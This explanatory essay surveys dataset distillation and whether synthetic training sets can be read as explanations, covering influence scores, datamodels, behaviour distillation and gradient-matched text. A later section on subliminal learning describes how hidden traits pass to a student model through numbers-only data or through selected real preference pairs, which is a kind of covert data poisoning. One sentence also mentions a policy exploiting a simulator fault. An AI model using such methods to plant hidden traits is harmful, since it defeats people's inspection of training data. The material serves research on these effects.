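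The surrogate's greater robustness, though usually desirable, means that it doesn't match the original model. Suppose attacks reduce the original's accuracy from 85% to 10% and the surrogate's from 60% to 30%. Someone who tested only the surrogate would underestimate how easily an attacker could fool the original. Even equal scores wouldn't show that the same changes fool both models. A more direct test would create the altered images by attacking the original, then check whether the surrogate makes the same mistakes on them.

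Robustness can also be built into a synthetic set. *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories* (2025) applies trajectory matching to networks trained on attacked images. Surrogates trained on the resulting set become more robust without seeing any attacked images. If the original model was also trained on attacked images, matching similar training runs might preserve some of its robustness, which could be lost by matching ordinary runs.

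## Whether people can read the examples as an explanation

A person could look at the Spawrious images and form a theory about the network. People can learn much less from looking at most synthetic images, so Yang and colleagues tried to use each image's effect on training to work out what it contributes.

### Removing one image at a time

They used the same sets of 100 synthetic CIFAR-10 images as in their other experiments:

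1. Train a surrogate on all 100 images.
2. Remove one synthetic image, x_d, and train a second surrogate on the other 99.
3. For each real test photograph x_t, compare the two surrogates' losses.
4. Put the image back and repeat with the next one.

The difference in loss is the influence of x_d on x_t:

I(x_d → x_t) = L(x_t; trained without x_d) − L(x_t; trained with all images)

Suppose a surrogate gives a photograph of a yellow car a 60% probability of being a car, and this falls to 20% when one synthetic image is missing. The loss rises from 0.51 to 1.61, so the synthetic image's influence on the photograph is 1.10.

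Researchers usually estimate each example's influence from derivatives, because retraining a network once for every example in a large dataset would take too long. These estimates can be unreliable. Yang and colleagues had only 100 synthetic images, so they could retrain the network once for each image instead of estimating.

They checked the measure in three ways. Influences calculated with a second random seed correlated strongly with those from the first. When they added each synthetic image to 100 real photographs instead of the other 99 synthetic images, the resulting influences had a moderately high correlation with the original ones, so an image's effect depends only partly on the rest of the synthetic set. Influence correlated very weakly with visual similarity, measured by the distance between a trained ResNet-18's features for the synthetic image and the photograph, although the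 most strongly influenced photographs tended to look somewhat like the synthetic image. For one synthetic car, the two most influenced photographs both showed orange cars.

CIFAR-10 has only ten class labels, so to put such patterns into words, Yang and colleagues asked LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, to describe the object and background in each photograph. They then read the descriptions of strongly influenced photographs and picked out recurring attributes. For each attribute, they ranked the test photographs by a synthetic image's influence and measured how well the ranking separated photographs with the attribute from those without it.

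Two of the BPTT images and one of the trajectory-matching images stood out for yellow cars. Surrogates trained on the BPTT set were also more accurate on yellow cars than those trained on the distribution-matching set. Yang and colleagues list nine notable BPTT images:

| Class of the synthetic image | Attributes of the photographs it influences most |
|---|---|
| Car | Yellow |
| Car | Parking lot, garage |
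| Plane | Parked, on the ground, runway |
| Plane | Jet flying through the sky |
| Bird | Flying, blue sky |
| Bird | Grassy field, tree, green |
| Deer | Grassy or snowy field |
| Frog | Muddy, rocky or dark background |
| Boat | Forest, lake, parked |

Most of these attributes describe the setting rather than the animal or vehicle. Some synthetic images had several themes. For example, one plane image made by trajectory matching influenced the model's predictions on photographs of both airliners over the ocean and red biplanes.

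The evidence is weaker than it looks because Yang and colleagues took the attributes from strongly influenced photographs and then tested whether influence predicted those attributes. They also highlighted the synthetic images with the best scores, and among 100 images some will score well by chance. It would be fairer to choose the attributes from one half of the test photographs and score them on the other half.

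Removing one image at a time can also miss information that several images share. If two synthetic images both help with yellow cars, removing either one may do little harm because the other is still there. Testing every pair would take 4,950 retraining runs.

More importantly, the method explains the surrogate rather than the original model, because both models in the formula trained only on synthetic images. The parking-lot result means that one image made the surrogate better at handling cars in parking lots. The original model learned from 5,000 photographs of cars and may recognise a car equally well anywhere. Finding out would require testing it on cars with their backgrounds changed.

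### Summaries made of real examples

A summary can also consist of prototypes, which are real examples chosen to represent the rest. *Data Distillation for Text Classification* (Li and Li, 2021) mentions their use in speeding up nearest-neighbour classification. With that method, a person can see exactly why an input got its label by comparing it with the prototype that supplied the label. The same comparison may not explain the decisions of a neural network trained on the prototypes.

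Prototypes are easier to read than synthetic images but less compact. Li and Li argue that any selection of examples can preserve only so much, because the discarded examples contain information that the remaining ones lack. The gap between selected and synthetic images can be large, as it was between random photographs and images made by trajectory matching on CIFAR-10.

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, keep the whole training set and ask how each example affects a particular prediction. A datamodel is a simple formula that predicts how a network will respond to one chosen test image, given only a list of which training examples the network saw:

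predicted margin = θ₀ + sum of θⱼ over the training examples j that were included

The margin is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, so a negative margin means a wrong answer. Suppose θ₀ is 0.2 for a photograph of a boat, a similar boat in the training set has a weight of 0.5, and a plane on water has a weight of −0.4. If all other weights are zero, a network trained on both images should have a margin of 0.3. Without the similar boat, the margin should fall to −0.2 and the network should misclassify the photograph.

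Ilyas and colleagues found the weights for CIFAR-10 by training 300,000 networks, each on a random half of the training set, and fitting a linear regression with a penalty that favours using few examples. On new random halves, the regression's predictions and the networks' actual outputs had a correlation above 0.99. The researchers also used the weights to find the training photographs that a network's prediction depends on. For about half the test photographs, removing fewer than 200 of these, or 0.4% of the training set, was enough to make networks misclassify the test photograph.

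Datamodels are fairly easy to read. The training photographs with the largest positive weights tend to resemble the test photograph and belong to the same class, and those with the most negative weights tend to resemble it but belong to other classes. But each test photograph has its own datamodel, with up to 50,000 weights. Someone can use datamodels to investigate a puzzling prediction but can't read all 10,000 of them to learn what the network does in general.

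Ilyas and colleagues stress that datamodels also describe the whole range of models that a learning algorithm produces, rather than one particular network. Still, datamodels measure the effect of real training data, which leave-one-out tests on a synthetic set do not. If yellow cars in the training set had large weights for yellow cars in the test set, that would support the claim that networks trained on real photographs learn something specific about yellow cars.

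### A policy in a few state-action pairs

The most readable synthetic sets so far may be in reinforcement learning, where a model learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions that earn a high total reward. *Behaviour Distillation* replaces the usual trial and error with a tiny synthetic set of states, each labelled with an action. It finds the set by an evolutionary search:

1. Make many copies of the current set and add random noise to each.
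2. Train a policy on each copy by ordinary supervised learning.
3. Run each policy in the environment and record its total reward.
4. Move the set towards the copies whose policies earned more, and repeat.

For Cartpole, where a cart has to keep a pole balanced, two labelled states are enough to train an optimal policy. One shows the pole leaning left and is labelled "go left", and the other is labelled "go right". For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, four state-action pairs are enough to train an expert policy, but the labels are torques, which are harder to interpret at a glance.

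The search doesn't use an expert policy, so the set is supposed to explain the policy trained on it, not a separate original model. This removes the main problem with the parking-lot image, which explained the surrogate when the question was about another model.

The paper makes a modest claim about interpretability. It describes the Cartpole set as intuitive, leaves a full explainability study for later, and recommends the sets as a starting point for testing hypotheses. For example, someone could change a state or an action, retrain the policy and see how its behaviour changes, which is quick with two or four examples.

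Larger sets are harder to read. Most of the robot experiments used 64 state-action pairs. In one of them, a policy trained to make a humanoid stand up exploited a fault in the simulated physics to launch it into the air. Asking people to spot this trick from the 64 pairs alone would be a good test of how readable the pairs are.

The synthetic states may also be impossible. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning into Single-Batch Datasets* (2025) points out that, in a related method, nothing forces a synthetic state to be in or near the set of states the environment can produce. A reader might therefore try to interpret a situation that never occurs.

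### Why distilled text is usually unreadable

Text can't be adjusted gradually the way pixels can, because a vocabulary has nothing halfway between "good" and "bad". Most methods for distilling text therefore optimise embeddings directly. An embedding is the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a token (a word or part of a word). The optimised embeddings don't correspond to any words, and replacing each with that of the nearest real word produces a string of unrelated words.

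Li and Li represented each synthetic text as a table of numbers, with 100 numbers for each word position, reasoning that the data only had to be useful to a network. Across eight datasets, synthetic sets with 0.1% or 0.01% as many examples as the original averaged about 92% of the full-data accuracy. On AG's News, which has four classes of news article, 30 synthetic texts per class gave 85.6% accuracy, compared with 71.3% for the same number of real articles and 88.2% for the full dataset. People could not read the 120 synthetic articles, and the articles would not work for a model with different word embeddings.

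#### Readable sentences from gradient matching

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Text Generation for Training Large Language Models via Gradient Matching*, produce synthetic text made of actual words. Their method, GRADMM, starts from a pre-trained language model and looks for sentences that would change it in the same direction as the real training data. It alternates between two versions of each sentence:

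1. Adjust the embeddings freely so that their gradient points the same way as the gradient from real data.
2. Replace each embedding with the closest real token, choosing only from the 200 tokens that the language model considers most likely at that point in the sentence.
3. Add a penalty that pulls the two versions together, and repeat for 30 rounds.

A final filter discards sentences that no longer fit their label and keeps those with the best gradient match. The method matches gradients only at the pre-trained weights, because fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly. If the mismatch there is at most ε, then throughout fine-tuning it stays below

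2βδ + ε

where δ is the furthest the weights move and β limits how quickly the gradients can change. This bound applies to the full gradient, but GRADMM normally matches only the last layer's gradient to save memory, so the guarantee doesn't fully cover the method as used.

Nguyen and colleagues tested GRADMM on film reviews (SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes) and on emotions in tweets. The table shows the accuracy of Phi, a small language model, after fine-tuning. "Selected real" is the better of two coreset methods.

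| Dataset | Before fine-tuning | Number of examples | GRADMM | Selected real | Random real | 1,000 random real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 69.6% | 5 | 87.0% | 76.6% | 53.6% | 91.2% |
| SST-2 | 69.6% | 100 | 90.0% | 89.6% | 89.7% | 91.2% |
| Tweet emotions | 43.7% | 5 | 84.2% | 56.5% | 56.5% | 96.3% |
| Tweet emotions | 43.7% | 100 | 86.4% | 86.1% | 83.4% | 96.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 65.8% | 5 | 82.6% | 73.4% | 73.7% | 88.4% |
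| Rotten Tomatoes | 65.8% | 100 | 85.2% | 84.0% | 84.3% | 88.4% |

The synthetic sentences are much better than random real ones with five examples, but less than a point better with 100 film reviews. Making the text readable did not reduce accuracy. On SST-2, readable text gave 90.0% accuracy, while choosing the nearest token without regard to the sentence produced strings of unrelated words and gave 80.8%.

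Nguyen and colleagues measure readability by perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict each word from the words before it. With 100 examples from SST-2, the synthetic sentences had a log-perplexity of 5.2, while random real reviews had 6.7. By this measure, the synthetic text is more readable than what people wrote, so the measure can't reflect how well a person understands the text.

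The published samples are recognisable as reviews, though some of the phrasing is odd. One negative example describes the action as "not impressive enough to keep me away from the action center". A reader can tell that the review is negative, but the label already shows that. The samples don't show whether the fine-tuned model relies on words such as "boring", on the length of the review or on something else.

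### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Sometimes the readable content of a dataset has nothing to do with what a model learns from it. Cloud and colleagues described such an effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. A student model acquires a trait from its teacher by training on data that seem unrelated to the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the best-known version of the experiment:

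1. Tell a language model in its system prompt, the instructions it receives before any conversation, that it loves cats. This is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue thousands of sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune a copy of the same language model on 10,000 of these answers, without the system prompt. This is the student.
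5. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

In a later experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), one student model named cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, even though a person who read all of its training data would have seen only numbers.

#### The same effect with handwritten digits

Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect on MNIST. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their network has 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three spare ones with no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on real digits using only the first ten outputs. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher and trains only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on 60,000 images of random noise.

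The students were trained without any digit images or any information about the ten digit outputs. They still classified real test digits with 55.3% accuracy on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

This is a clearer case than the surrogates *DD-Ranking* trained on noise with soft labels, because here even the labels contain nothing about the classes that a person could read.

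#### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain these results. It applies when the teacher and student begin with the same weights and the teacher takes one small training step. If the student then takes one small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, that step will tend to lower the loss the teacher was trained to reduce. At worst, it leaves that loss unchanged to a first approximation.

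With squared error, the argument takes only a few lines. Let d be the teacher's change in weights, and let J be a table of how much each of the student's training outputs changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about Jd. The student's step is therefore proportional to JᵀJd, and its overlap with the teacher's step is

dᵀJᵀJd = ‖Jd‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's step. The choice of inputs changes J, which changes the size of the overlap but not its sign.

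The theorem covers only a single step. Kitkana and Arora compared two gradients at each step of a full training run, one for imitating the spare outputs and one for classifying digits. The gradients were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but their overlap was positive on 78% of steps. When they removed the overlapping part from each update, digit accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the students learned to imitate the spare outputs just as well. The digit accuracy therefore came from a tiny part of each update.

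#### Limits and disagreements

Subliminal learning through numbers works mainly when the teacher and student share a base model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They find that the teacher's system prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they replaced the student's activity along this vector with that of the untrained model, more than half of the acquired behaviour disappeared. Different models represent concepts differently, so a vector that represents cats in one model generally won't in another.

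The same account helps predict which traits transfer. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals and found that traits whose vectors had little effect when added directly usually didn't transfer. This was true of raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs. In this case, comparing the internals of the two models explained what the student had learned, which reading its training data would not have done.

The signal is also fragile. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroys it. However, *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports that random numbers and gibberish transfer a preference better than medical text, so more meaningful data do not necessarily work better.

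Subliminal learning can depend on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT. With the same prompt at test time, 97.9% of the student's answers mentioned wolves. This fell to 13.0% with no system prompt and to 0.9% with a prompt that introduced the model as Qwen. They found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1.

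They also concluded that the effect is an artefact of LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds a small correction to each of a model's weight matrices. The rank of the correction limits how many independent directions it can change. In their experiments, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights.

Feng and colleagues dispute the first part of this result. When they chose the best learning rate separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. With 25,800 examples, the student named cat 3% of the time after full fine-tuning, compared with 87% at rank 1. Penalties on large weight changes and more unique examples also strengthened transfer. Full fine-tuning did transfer the trait when given orders of magnitude more data than a rank-2 correction needs. They conclude that constraining how far a model can change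 encourages the effect, whether or not the constraint comes from LoRA.

### Whether the visible content does the teaching

These experiments don't show that ordinary synthetic sets work this way. They used thousands of examples, and a surrogate trained from fresh random weights doesn't share a starting point with the original model. But the two often do share one when both are fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model. GRADMM also chooses its sentences for their gradient at the pre-trained weights, so a sentence could have the right effect on the model for reasons unrelated to what it means to a reader.

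Training a different base model on the same sentences helps test whether models learn from their visible content. Nguyen and colleagues did this with 20 sentences per dataset, made using Phi. On SST-2, Llama-3.2-1B reached 89.4% accuracy and OPT-1.3B reached 87.0% after training on these sentences, compared with 88.4% and 88.7% after training on random real reviews. Hidden signals usually transfer poorly between models, so these models probably learned mostly from the visible content. Another test would be to paraphrase the sentences and retrain. If accuracy stays about the same, the meaning matters more than the exact wording.

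Using only real examples doesn't rule out the problem. Feng and colleagues also tested logit-linear selection, which picks pairs of responses from an existing dataset of preferences. Each pair has a prompt p, a preferred response r⁺ and a rejected response r⁻. The method scores the pair by how much a hidden instruction s, such as a love of cats, would increase a model's relative preference for r⁺:

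w = log[π(r⁺ | p, s) / π(r⁻ | p, s)] − log[π(r⁺ | p) / π(r⁻ | p)]

π is the probability that the model assigns to a response. If the instruction changes the ratio from 2 to 3, w is log(1.5), or about 0.41. The method keeps the highest-scoring pairs, and a model trained on them can acquire the trait even though nobody wrote or generated any new examples. Such a selection is called a coreset, and every item in it is readable.

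People can sometimes spot the signal. In a related experiment called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary questions and a filter removes any answer that refers to what the teacher prefers. According to Feng and colleagues, later work found that the remaining answers still contain subtle traces of the preference, and that people and language models can often identify it by reading those answers.

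### Testing what a reader can predict

The evidence in this section that people can understand the examples is mostly indirect. Yang and colleagues rely on influence scores and their own inspection, GRADMM on perplexity, and *Behaviour Distillation* on examples that seem intuitive. A direct test would measure how well people can use the examples to predict what the original model will do.

One group of people could study the synthetic set, including any soft labels, while a second group studied the same number of randomly chosen real examples with the same kind of labels. A third group would see only the class names. All three groups would then predict the original model's answers on new photographs.

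Readers can predict the original model's answers well without knowing anything about it if it classifies most of the test photographs correctly. If the model is 83% accurate, someone who always names the correct class will predict its answer 83% of the time. On a sample in which the model gets half the photographs wrong, that strategy scores 50%. Adding altered photographs, such as a ship in dry dock or a yellow car repainted blue, would show whether readers had understood which cues the model uses.
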